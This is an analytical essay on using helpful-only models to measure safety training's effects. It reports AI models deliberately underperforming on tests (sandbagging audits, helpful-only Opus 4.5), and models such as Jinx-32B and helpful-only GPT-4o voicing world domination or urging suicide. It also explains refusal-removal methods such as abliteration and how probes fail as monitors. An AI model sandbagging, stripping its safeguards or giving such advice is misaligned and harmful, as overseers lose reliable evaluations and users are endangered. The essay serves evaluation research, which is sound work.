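The fully trained versions of these models refused the tasks. If Anthropic had tested only those versions, the four models would have looked the same, and readers would not have known that any of them could earn most of the available points.

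The differences between the helpful-only models are less certain. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 2.5 points in one scenario and 2 in the other, but these are medians of eight attempts, reported without a margin of error. Anthropic judges that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign, so a score of 26 out of 32 doesn't mean the model could carry out 81% of one.

The refusals are also limited as evidence. Anthropic attributes them to both scenarios clearly violating its usage policy, so the result applies only to requests that don't hide their purpose. An operator who asked for the posts one at a time under a harmless pretext might get some of them, and the helpful-only score roughly indicates how much that operator could gain.

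The July card describes the helpful-only model in this test as having "reduced harmlessness training", and says that earlier releases followed the same practice. The phrase "reduced safety training" in the Opus 5.5 card therefore probably doesn't indicate a new method. Neither phrase specifies how many refusals remained, and any remaining refusals would have lowered the scores in the table.

### The case for publishing both results

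Outside researchers rarely have access to a developer's helpful-only model. Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI worked around this in their 2025 paper. To measure dangerous knowledge without refusals affecting the result, they used WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that are related to dangerous knowledge but harmless enough that models almost never refuse them.

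The test of willingness used open-ended requests that GPT-4o had rewritten from the questions. It included only the 39 requests that an automatic filter classed as unsafe, and a grading model judged whether each answer complied.

| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
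| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Reporting only accuracy would make o1 and GPT-4o look equally risky. If the report gave only compliance, o1 would look as risky as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though it would be more useful to someone who got past the refusals by using a jailbreak, a fine-tuning service or stolen weights.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a July 2025 summary, sets thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance to show how the two results might guide a decision. By these thresholds, OpenAI could offer o1 through a controlled service but would have to protect its weights, while GPT-4o would need stronger safety measures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro fall below both thresholds and might be safe even with wider access. The team calls the thresholds arbitrary and notes that if 80% accuracy were acceptable, all four models might be suitable for release, but GPT-4o's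 compliance would still be a warning about the next, more capable model.

With only 39 requests, a compliance rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points in each direction. GPT-4o's lead over the others is too large to be chance, but the difference between 10% and 15% is only two requests. GPT-4o also wrote the open-ended versions, and may have phrased them in ways it tends to answer. The accuracy figures have a different weakness, since choosing the right answer from a list is easier than producing it.

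Bowen and colleagues respond to the objection that developers don't need to test both capability and refusal to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The developer needs to show only that the model can't do the harm or that it reliably refuses to. They reply that the result the safety case doesn't rely on still helps with planning for failures and for future models. This is convincing for a developer who relies on refusals, because refusals sometimes fail and the developer needs to know what happens then. It is less convincing for a developer whose model isn't dangerous, because that model's refusal rate is only a rough guide to the next model's, which the developer will have to test anyway.

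Another objection is that making a helpful-only model just for testing creates another dangerous model that could be stolen. Bowen and colleagues accept that this is a real risk, and recommend strict security and limited access.

### When the two factors don't multiply

The same team also made its own helpful-only models. It fine-tuned five Llama models that Meta has released for anyone to download, training each on 55 harmful requests paired with detailed answers. The table shows each result as a proportion, before and after this training. The last two columns use the 39 unsafe chemistry requests.

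| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Refusals | Accuracy on unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.74 → 0.08 | 0.15 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.18 → 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 0.18 → 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.46 → 0.08 | 0.15 → 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.21 | 0.15 → 0.23 |

Refusals fell sharply while multiple-choice accuracy hardly moved, as should happen if the training changed the models' willingness to answer but not their ability. The last column doesn't fit that explanation, because a model that attempts more of the requests should get more of them right, but accuracy on the requests rose for only one of the five models.

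Llama 3.1 8B attempted 20% of the requests before the training and 92% after it. Its accuracy across all requests went from 0.18 to 0.15, so its success rate on the requests it attempted fell from 0.18/0.20 = 90% to 0.15/0.92 = 16%. Such a large loss of ability is hard to believe when its multiple-choice score fell by only 0.02.

Grading errors are a more likely cause. The original Llama 3.2 3B was graded as answering only 16% of the requests but as answering 18% correctly, so the grader must have marked some refusals as correct answers or some answers as refusals. Bowen and colleagues point out such inconsistencies and put more trust in the multiple-choice results. The fine-tuning may also have made the open-ended answers worse. To separate ability from willingness in a score, a developer needs a grader that reliably tells a refusal from a failed attempt.

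### Removing refusals and adding skill

Someone who has a model's weights can do more than remove its refusals. They can also train it to be better at the harmful task. OpenAI studied both steps before it released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, in August 2025. If F is the score of the safety-trained model, H its score after training against refusals, and D its score after further training in a dangerous field, then

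D − F = (H − F) + (D − H)

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) created the helpful-only version with a short extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded complying with unsafe requests. This stage mostly changed the model's willingness: refusals fell to nearly zero, and its score on GPQA, a general science benchmark, stayed the same. The team then trained for biology and for cybersecurity, which mostly added new skill. They used OpenAI's best methods and assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing.

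On Gryphon Free Response, a biology test with written answers, the safety-trained model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. Human experts score about 20%, and the biology-trained version beat them. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to a web-browsing tool. A reader who saw only the 0.0 and the final score might have credited the specialised training with far more of the improvement than it produced.

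In cybersecurity, the original model never refused, so there were no refusals to remove. Specialised training on hacking exercises raised the score on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it had hints. Most failures were general, such as poor time management and trouble with tools.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the model with o3, an earlier OpenAI model. They didn't use a helpful-only o3 for the cybersecurity tests because the ordinary one refused only 0.7% of the time. This shortcut was reasonable because, if removing refusals changes nothing else, it can raise a score by at most the share of tasks the model refused, which here is 0.7 percentage points.

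Helpful-only training also helped the team study a safety measure applied during pretraining. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data that gpt-oss learned from, but hadn't done this for o4-mini, which has similar general abilities. The team used the same data to train both models not to refuse, and found they performed about equally well in biology. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the data reduction, but differences in refusals didn't distort it.

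The comparison with other companies' open models is less even, because the team gave those models no extra training and used jailbreaks and repeated sampling when the models refused. This probably understates what the other models could do and makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine the team's conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the existing risk.

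According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach its "High" level of biological or cyber capability even after this training. The card's other results describe the model's default performance unless otherwise noted. Those results come from the released version, while Wallace and colleagues used a near-final checkpoint, so subtracting a score in one document from a score in the other doesn't give an exact result.

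### Reporting the highest score across snapshots

For chemical and biological risk, Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 5 along with a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate the upper limit of the model's capabilities, because one version may refuse a question that another answers, and underestimating a dangerous ability can have serious consequences.

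The highest score is a poor "before" value, though. If the final model is one of the versions tested, its score can't be above the highest, so the comparison can show a loss or no change but never a gain. The highest scores on two tests may also come from different versions, in which case no single model had both.

Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose that several snapshots have the same true score μ, and that each measured score includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The highest of the measured scores will usually come from a snapshot that was lucky. For two snapshots with scores X and Y,

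max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The first term averages μ. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of √2 × s, so the average size of |X − Y| is 2s/√π, and the second term averages s/√π, or about 0.56s. The same kind of calculation for more snapshots gives:

| Number of snapshots | Average excess of the highest score over the true score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 4 | 1.03s |

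If the final model is one of four equally able snapshots, its score averages μ, while the highest of the four scores averages μ + 1.03s. Subtracting the highest score from the final model's score would therefore show an average loss of 1.03s, even though no ability was lost.

The bias is smaller if the snapshots' errors are correlated, for example because one run of the test was easier for all of them. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the figures in the table are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The bias is also smaller when one snapshot really is much better than the rest.

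If the noise level were s = 0.02, an invented figure, the highest score among four snapshots with a true score of 0.78 would average about 0.80. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on its two long virology tasks, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. The first score is close enough to the threshold for a bias of this size to matter. It made no difference to Anthropic's decision, because the company already treated the model as able to give significant help with known biological weapons. Overestimating is also the safer error when a test is meant to estimate the upper limit of a model's capability.

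Comparisons between releases are more vulnerable to this bias, because its size depends on how many snapshots the developer tested. At the same noise level, a model with four snapshots would gain about 0.01 over an equally good model with two. On a virology test with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.47. An advantage of 0.01 would be about a third of Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 but only about a twelfth of its lead over Opus 4.8. A developer can avoid the bias by choosing the best snapshot with one run of the test and scoring it with a fresh run.

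Anthropic based its conclusion about Opus 5 on more than these scores. It also asked models to plan a protein-design project within 24 hours and a budget of $10,000, with a target of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Opus 5 made two attempts at different effort settings and delivered 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other. Partly because of these results, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be the stronger model.

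Three runs are not much evidence, and the Opus 5 runs on the long project used an early snapshot that later training may have improved. For the automated tests, Anthropic used the best of several versions.

### Checking elicitation against a known ability

Researchers don't know an ordinary model's true ability, so they can't tell how close an elicited score comes to it. They get around this by training models to hide an ability. The usual method is password-locking, which trains a model to perform badly unless its prompt contains a password. Researchers use the password to measure the real ability, then test whether other methods can reach it without the password.

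*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability, even when they covered only a restricted domain. Reinforcement learning, which needs a way to judge answers but no demonstrations, also often worked, though somewhat less reliably.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made the hidden ability harder to reach with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal activations a behaviour depends on. Prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, both in these models and in ordinary password-locked ones. Activation steering, which alters a model's activations while it runs, did not recover it. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. So a developer who validates a prompting method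 on multiple-choice questions can't assume that it works for coding.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test with FAR.AI and Anthropic. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team prepare five models and another team work out which of them were underperforming. Two were. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many tests, and Oak did so only on a test of hacking exercises. Without the password, the methods had these effects:

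| Method | Cedar | Oak | Models hiding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Small gains | 8 points on the hacking test | Some gained more than Cedar |
| Training on one correct demonstration from the same test | Rose above its score with the password | 35 points on the hacking test, compared with 13 from the password | 10 points in some cases |
| Training on a demonstration from a different test | Large gains on most tests | Almost no gain | 10 points in one case |
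| Training against refusals | No gain | No gain | No gain |

The last row matters most for helpful-only models. Training against refusals brought the refusal rate close to zero, but it didn't recover the hidden ability, and performance on most tests got worse. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities this way, though often with training data much closer to the tests. A helpful-only model made by training against refusals may still be sandbagging, so Anthropic had good reason to include helpful-only transcripts in its sandbagging review. But a clean review isn't strong reassurance, because the team in the UK study found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

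Fine-tuning on the test itself recovered Oak's hidden ability but also raised its score further. The password raised the score by 13 points and fine-tuning on a single demonstration raised it by 35, so about 22 points of the second gain weren't hidden ability. Some of this could be new learning, since a worked example can teach a model how to use the tools or set out an answer. Some may be luck, because the team trained for many rounds and kept the one with the biggest gain, which biases the result upward, as choosing the best snapshot does. On tic-tac-toe, most models improved to near-perfect play because their opponent always made the same moves, so they could win by copying the demonstration.

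Nobody could have divided Oak's 35 points into hidden ability and everything else without the password, and developers have no such password for real models. The fine-tuned score is still useful because it measures how well the model performs after a small amount of training that an attacker with the weights could also do. It doesn't show how much the model was holding back before that training. Taylor and colleagues draw a similar distinction, and recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even though the training is less reliable for detecting sandbagging.

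A control can help the developer estimate how much of the gain is new learning. The developer gives the same demonstration to a model that it trusts not to be hiding anything, then compares the gains. However, models differ in how they respond to the same treatment, which is why comparisons with the trusted model misled the investigators in the prompting tests. An earlier version of the same model would probably be a better control, if the developer has reason to think the underperformance began later.

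Fine-tuning could also fail to bring out a model's full ability. Cedar and Oak learned fixed rules about when to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues caution that a model with its own goals might resist elicitation in ways these models didn't. Such a model could perform well on tasks that resemble its training and still underperform on others. The study's tests also had clear right answers, whereas for open-ended research a developer may have no correct demonstrations to train on and no reliable way to grade the results.

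## Is a helpful-only model the final model without its safety training?

A helpful-only model is usually not the final model without its safety training. To make one, a developer has to train a model differently, train it for longer or edit its weights, and any of these can change more than how often the model refuses. The difference between the final and helpful-only models also includes those other changes, which are the H − P term in the earlier formula.

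### Three ways to make one

A developer can make a helpful-only model by branching off before harmlessness training begins and continuing without it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-4o. OpenAI filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the training data, then trained the model to answer every request, using a second model to score the answers. The resulting model lacked the safety examples, but it also had a training step that the ordinary GPT-4o never had. If the main model is later trained on coding or tool use, the helpful-only branch may lack that training as well.

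A developer can also train a finished model to stop refusing, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. The resulting model has had all the safety training and then a further stage that rewards the opposite behaviour, and it may retain traces of the safety training.

Anyone with the weights can also suppress refusal inside the model. Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They recorded a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a vector r, the "refusal direction". They then removed that direction from every activation x:

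r̂ = r / ‖r‖

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The edited activation x′ is the original activation without its component along r̂. With this edit, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions often complied. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. Abliteration makes the removal permanent by changing the weights so that the model can no longer produce activations along r̂.

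Abliteration adds no training, so the edited model has had exactly as much training as the original. But the edit applies to every prompt, harmful or not, and removes anything else the model used the refusal direction for. It can also leave some refusals in place. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 11 categories of refusal have distinct directions and that some components of refusal remained after ablation.

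Developers disclose little about their methods. Anthropic's wording, "removed" or "reduced", doesn't specify the method. OpenAI is more specific, but its descriptions are only a sentence or two long and leave out how long the training lasted. Wallace and colleagues explain that they shared only high-level details because a full recipe could help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold the training data, but a much weaker reason not to say which checkpoint the helpful-only model started from, which is what readers most need to know.

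### What training against refusals also changes

In June 2026, researchers from MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, two programmes for people entering AI safety research, published a study of what else changes in helpful-only models. They tested Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, an abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and Jinx-32B, which is based on Qwen3-32B.

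Zhao and Dong (2025) say their Jinx models answer every request while keeping the original's reasoning and instruction following. The June team found that Jinx-32B often suggested dangerous or criminal actions and wrote of wanting world domination in reply to harmless, open-ended questions. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. This finding doesn't contradict the claim about capabilities, because a model can reason as well as before and still give terrible advice.

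Anthropic's three helpful-only models behaved differently. The Sonnet 4 version was occasionally misaligned, usually expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help more. The Sonnet 4.5 version still refused many harmful requests, and when it complied, it often expressed regret if the user asked about it afterwards. The Opus 4.5 version also refused some requests.

The team didn't know how developers had made these models, so it also trained its own from Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train them to comply with harmful requests, and mixed in maths questions to preserve general ability. The new models showed many of the same problems, and misalignment generally grew as training went on. In a control, the team replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of benign data. Harmful compliance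 stayed low and no serious misalignment appeared, which is good evidence that the anti-refusal data, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the problems.

Branching from an earlier point doesn't necessarily prevent refusals. When the team trained base models to follow instructions using only benign maths dialogues, some still often refused harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that a helpful-only o3-mini, which OpenAI trained without safety data, also refused in some domains, possibly because pretraining text contains many examples of AI assistants refusing. Removing the model's refusals takes anti-refusal training, which in the June study often produced more misalignment in base models than in models that had already had harmlessness training.

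Different training can reduce these side effects. The team wrote a constitution for a helpful-only assistant and trained models on questions about it, in some cases adding synthetic documents that described the character. These models complied just as readily as those with plain anti-refusal training but were less misaligned and expressed less regret, though they still tended to go along with users' delusions. They are probably better for capability testing. However, they have a new drawback as a baseline, because they have learned a whole character that the final model never had.

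The starting model also matters. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) compared the ordinary gpt-oss-20b with copies they had first trained on a constitution containing a rule against harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward all the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The ordinary model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The constitution-trained models learned more slowly but reached about the same rate by step 120.

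Their reasoning was quite different, though. In 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models first argued that their rules didn't cover the request, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The ordinary model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. The experiment used a small model that learned to comply only with requests in a particular format, so it wasn't a full helpful-only model. Still, the result shows that two models can refuse at nearly the same rate after the same anti-refusal training but reach their answers in different ways.

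### Political answers in Qwen models

Some oddities of a helpful-only model come from the model it was made from. Ordinary Qwen models avoid subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, and often repeat the party's position when they do answer. The June team measured how often several models refused such questions or took the party's line. These are the results with reasoning switched on. The last column is the first minus the second:

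| Model | Refused or took the party's line | Took the party's line | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 93.5% | 72.5% | 21.0% |
| Abliterated Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0% |
| Jinx-32B | 55.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Helpful-only Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Abliteration eliminated the refusals, and party-line answers rose by 24 percentage points. The simpler explanation is that the bias was already there and the refusals had been hiding part of it. Someone who treated the abliterated model as "Qwen without its safety training" would instead conclude that safety training had made Qwen less partisan. With reasoning off, refusals fell by 20 points but party-line answers rose by only 12, so some refusals were replaced by answers that didn't take the party's line.

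A discussion of the study raised the harder case of AuditBench, a collection of Llama and Qwen models that researchers fine-tuned to have known behaviours for auditors to find. A commenter had noticed that the Qwen models gave party-line answers, and he recalled that their training data came from a helpful-only Sonnet. He wondered whether they had picked up Sonnet's traits through subliminal learning, in which a model acquires traits of the model that generated its training data even though the data never mention them.

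One of the study's researchers thought this unlikely, because helpful-only Sonnet is far less censored than any Qwen model and the effect mostly requires the two models to share a base. The researcher thought Qwen itself was the more likely source, but hadn't tested Qwen3-14B, the version in AuditBench. The commenter suggested that almost any fine-tuning might weaken the refusals and expose the party-line answers underneath. The inheritance explanation fits the available numbers best. Testing the original Qwen3-14B alongside a copy fine-tuned on unrelated, harmless data would help settle the question.

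### The same harmful training from two starting points

Wang and colleagues tested whether safety training changes what a model learns later. They fine-tuned ordinary GPT-4o and helpful-only GPT-4o on thousands of examples of either insecure code or bad advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance. They then used 44 unrelated prompts to measure how often each model showed malicious intent or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Both became misaligned to a similar degree, so prior safety training made no meaningful difference.

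Safety training did seem to make a difference with reinforcement learning. The team rewarded ordinary and helpful-only versions of o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned. The team suggests that the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers. If a model already gives malicious answers occasionally, the reward can reinforce them. But the experiment can't show whether safety training protected the ordinary o3-mini or the way OpenAI built the helpful-only version made it more vulnerable.

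OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% on the misalignment test before any harmful fine-tuning. About half of the misaligned responses recommended suicide, with detailed instructions, to users who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their lives. Most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions. OpenAI had trained this model to supply cruel insults and self-harm instructions on request, and Wang and colleagues think the model generalised from that training. The lack of safety examples may also have contributed, since some could have taught the model how to respond to a person in distress.

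Further training can enlarge such differences. When the team fine-tuned helpful-only GPT-4o on benign human-written data, misalignment rose to as much as three times its original level, mostly in the same few areas. Two models can therefore become more different after identical later training because of how the developer made one of them.

### The side effects of abliteration

In most tests, the abliterated models keep most of their general ability. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports scores for six models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Removing the refusal direction changed five of the scores by less than a point. The sixth model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. To check how much damage comes from removing any direction, the researchers also removed a random one from Qwen3-32B, and it scored 74.8%.

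Losses were larger in other tests. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), scores on three standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 7.1 points. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that lost 12.3% of its general performance on average and 27.8% on the science test GPQA Diamond. A developer can't assume from someone else's benchmark results that its own helpful-only model is unharmed.

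Benchmarks may also miss a change in disposition. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave ordinary and abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model the same briefings on 60 Polish shares and asked them to predict whether each share would rise or fall. No model refused in any of the 21,600 decisions, so any difference was a side effect of abliteration. The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen.

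Fafuła's study is a preprint by a single researcher, and both abliterated models came from the same source, huihui-ai. In an independent test, huihui-ai's abliteration lowered a Qwen model's TruthfulQA score by about six points, while the original method had lowered a larger Qwen model's score by little more than one. Some of the effects Fafuła measured may therefore result from a crude edit. Anyone who uses a ready-made abliterated model as a baseline has the same problem.

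### Why a difference in features can't be credited to safety training

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sparse autoencoder element labelled "refusal" is active on 40% of harmful prompts in the checkpoint before safety training, 42% in the final model, and 10% in the helpful-only model. Safety training raised the figure by only 2 points, and making the helpful-only model lowered it by 30. Someone who compared only the final and helpful-only models could easily report that safety training had raised it by 32 points.

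The change in the helpful-only model might not be specific to refusal either. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on misaligned data suppressed features for refusal, empathetic language, crisis response and the model's identity as an assistant. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active. A helpful-only model with some emergent misalignment might show the same pattern, and its weaker refusal feature would then be part of a broader change in character.

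Wang and colleagues found one feature, which they call the "toxic persona", that was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Increasing the feature in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models suppressed them, which shows that the feature affects behaviour. But if the comparison were between a final model and a helpful-only one, even this evidence wouldn't show which training step had changed the feature.

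The choice of helpful-only model can affect the result of a before-and-after comparison. The June team fitted emotion probes on Qwen3-30B-A3B and applied them to several helpful-only versions of that model. The versions trained on a constitution had lower readings for "guilty" and "desperate", and higher ones for "calm", than the version with plain anti-refusal training. A final model could therefore appear more or less "guilty" than its helpful-only counterpart depending on which version the developer chose. However, the gap in readings between harmful and benign prompts within each model didn't differ meaningfully between training methods.

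### Using an imperfect model to estimate a ceiling

A developer might reply that none of this matters much for estimating a capability ceiling, because a strange personality doesn't stop a model from completing a task. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only o3 as an approximate upper bound on what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into harmless parts. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.6 were stronger in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work, and counted the highest score from any snapshot.

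The reply is right about high scores. If a helpful-only model completes a dangerous task, someone can get that ability out of a model closely related to the final one, and it hardly matters how the developer removed the refusals. A low score is less informative, because the process of making the model helpful-only may have damaged it or left it unwilling to do its best. The June team gave models an arithmetic test and a goal that a high score would endanger. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed much more often than ordinary Opus 4.5, which often recognised the set-up as an evaluation and rejected it. Removing refusals can therefore increase sandbagging, though this may rarely affect the results of capability tests, since most of them don't give the model a reason to fail.

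### Checks before using one as a baseline

A developer that wants to use a helpful-only model to measure the effect of safety training should first compare it with the final model on harmless tasks from the same field, such as ordinary virology questions if the test concerns biological weapons. Both models need the same prompts and settings. Fafuła had to discard an entire run because the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions.

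Similar scores are only convincing if the test is large enough. Suppose that on n questions the final model alone answers b correctly and the helpful-only model alone answers c correctly. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 1,000 questions, b = 60 and c = 40, the difference is 2 points and the standard error is about 1 point. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 4 points. A developer who called the models equally able would overlook a possible 4-point loss.

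Refusal rates need checking on the actual test items, separately for each subject, because a model can comply with nearly every request in one subject and refuse in another. Partial refusals and warnings also count as refusals if they lower the score.

To check whether training length explains a difference, the developer can train a control model as the June team did, starting from the same checkpoint as the helpful-only model and training for the same number of steps, but with harmless examples in place of the anti-refusal ones. If this control differs from the final model in the same way as the helpful-only model does, the difference probably comes from the extra training or the shared starting point and has little to do with refusals.

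A second helpful-only model, made by another method, is the most direct test of whether construction matters. If H₁ and H₂ are the results from the two models, then

(F − H₁) − (F − H₂) = H₂ − H₁

Both comparisons use the same final model, so any disagreement between them comes from the helpful-only models or from measurement noise. Agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because different methods of making a helpful-only model can have the same side effect. In the June study, both the abliterated Qwen and several of the trained helpful-only models went along with users' delusions. A developer who had compared the final model with the abliterated Qwen and one of those trained models would have found the same difference twice, and might have wrongly attributed all of it to safety training.

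## Can an interpretability result from one checkpoint be compared with another?

Researchers can compare interpretability results from two checkpoints, but the measured difference depends on the tool as well as the models. Training can change how a model stores information without changing what it stores. A developer measuring a model before and after a safety intervention can fit a tool once and reuse it unchanged (a frozen tool) or fit it again on the second model (a refitted tool), and the two approaches can give different results.

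### Frozen and refitted tools

A linear probe can separate hazardous requests from harmless ones by computing a weighted sum w · h of the activation h and classing the request as hazardous if the sum is above a cut-off. Suppose the preceding checkpoint encodes hazard mainly along one direction, and safety training moves that information to another. The old weights now pick up little of it, so the frozen probe does badly on the final model, even though the final model's activations separate the requests as well as before. A refitted probe learns new weights and does well, but its score doesn't show that the information moved. A developer who monitors a product with the old probe therefore couldn't tell from that score that the monitor had stopped working.

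Testing each probe on both checkpoints shows both effects. In the earlier invented example, the probe fitted on the preceding checkpoint (P) had an accuracy of 0.90, and the probe fitted separately on the final model (F) had an accuracy of 0.84. The other two numbers below are also invented.

| | Tested on P | Tested on F |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted on P | 0.90: how well a probe could do before the intervention | 0.71: how well the old probe works after it |
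| Probe fitted on F | 0.85: how well the new probe's direction would have worked before the intervention | 0.84: how well a probe can do after it |

If A(T, M) is the accuracy of a probe fitted on T and tested on M, the frozen probe's fall splits into two parts:

A(P, F) − A(P, P) = [A(F, F) − A(P, P)] + [A(P, F) − A(F, F)]

−0.19 = −0.06 − 0.13

The −0.06 is the change in what a freshly fitted probe can recover, and the −0.13 is the additional drop from using the old probe on the new model. A system card that gave only the frozen-probe result would show a loss three times as large as the loss with a refitted probe.

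The new probe, fitted on F, also scores 0.85 on P, so its direction already carried most of the information before the intervention. The old probe had probably relied partly on other cues that training then changed. If the new probe had scored about 0.5 on P, which is no better than guessing when half the requests are hazardous, the information would have moved to a direction that hadn't carried it before.

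A frozen probe can also fail for a trivial reason. If training adds the same vector c to every activation, the probe computes

w · (h + c) = w · h + w · c

Every sum changes by the same amount, so the probe still ranks the requests correctly, but its cut-off is in the wrong place. Moving the cut-off fixes this, and the weights don't need refitting. A developer should check for this kind of uniform shift before concluding that a representation has moved.

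Refitting adds noise, because two probes fitted on different samples will give slightly different results even on the same checkpoint. If each probe's result has a standard deviation of σ from fitting, and the two fits are independent, the difference between the results has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With σ = 0.02, that is about 0.028, so the fall of 0.06 is only about twice the noise. A frozen probe is fitted once and used on both checkpoints, so some of its fitting error cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. The developer can estimate σ by fitting the probe several times on the same checkpoint.

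### How well sparse autoencoders transfer

Most of the published evidence on reusing tools concerns sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train. In the July 2024 post *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane and colleagues replaced a model's middle-layer activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. An autoencoder fitted on the base model did about as well in the chat model as one fitted on the chat model itself, for both Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

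For Mistral-7B, the team also measured the share of the variation in the activations that each autoencoder reproduced:

| | Tested on base model | Tested on chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on base model | 68.1% | 60.9% |
| Fitted on chat model | 52.6% | 69.2% |

By this measure, the frozen base autoencoder was 7.2 percentage points worse on the chat model, while refitting gave a result 1.1 points better than the original. But the frozen autoencoder raised text-prediction error by about the same amount in both models, 0.12 in the base model and 0.10 in the chat model. Whether the tool transferred therefore depends on the measure. It also depends on the direction, because the chat autoencoder did much worse on the base model than the base autoencoder did on the chat model.

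These results exclude unusually large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and which the autoencoders failed to reconstruct across models. Transfer also failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during chat training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer Across Base and Finetuned Language Models?*, another post from 2024, found that transfer depends on the model and on the fine-tuning process. A developer can't assume that a tool will work after a new kind of safety training just because it worked after the last one.

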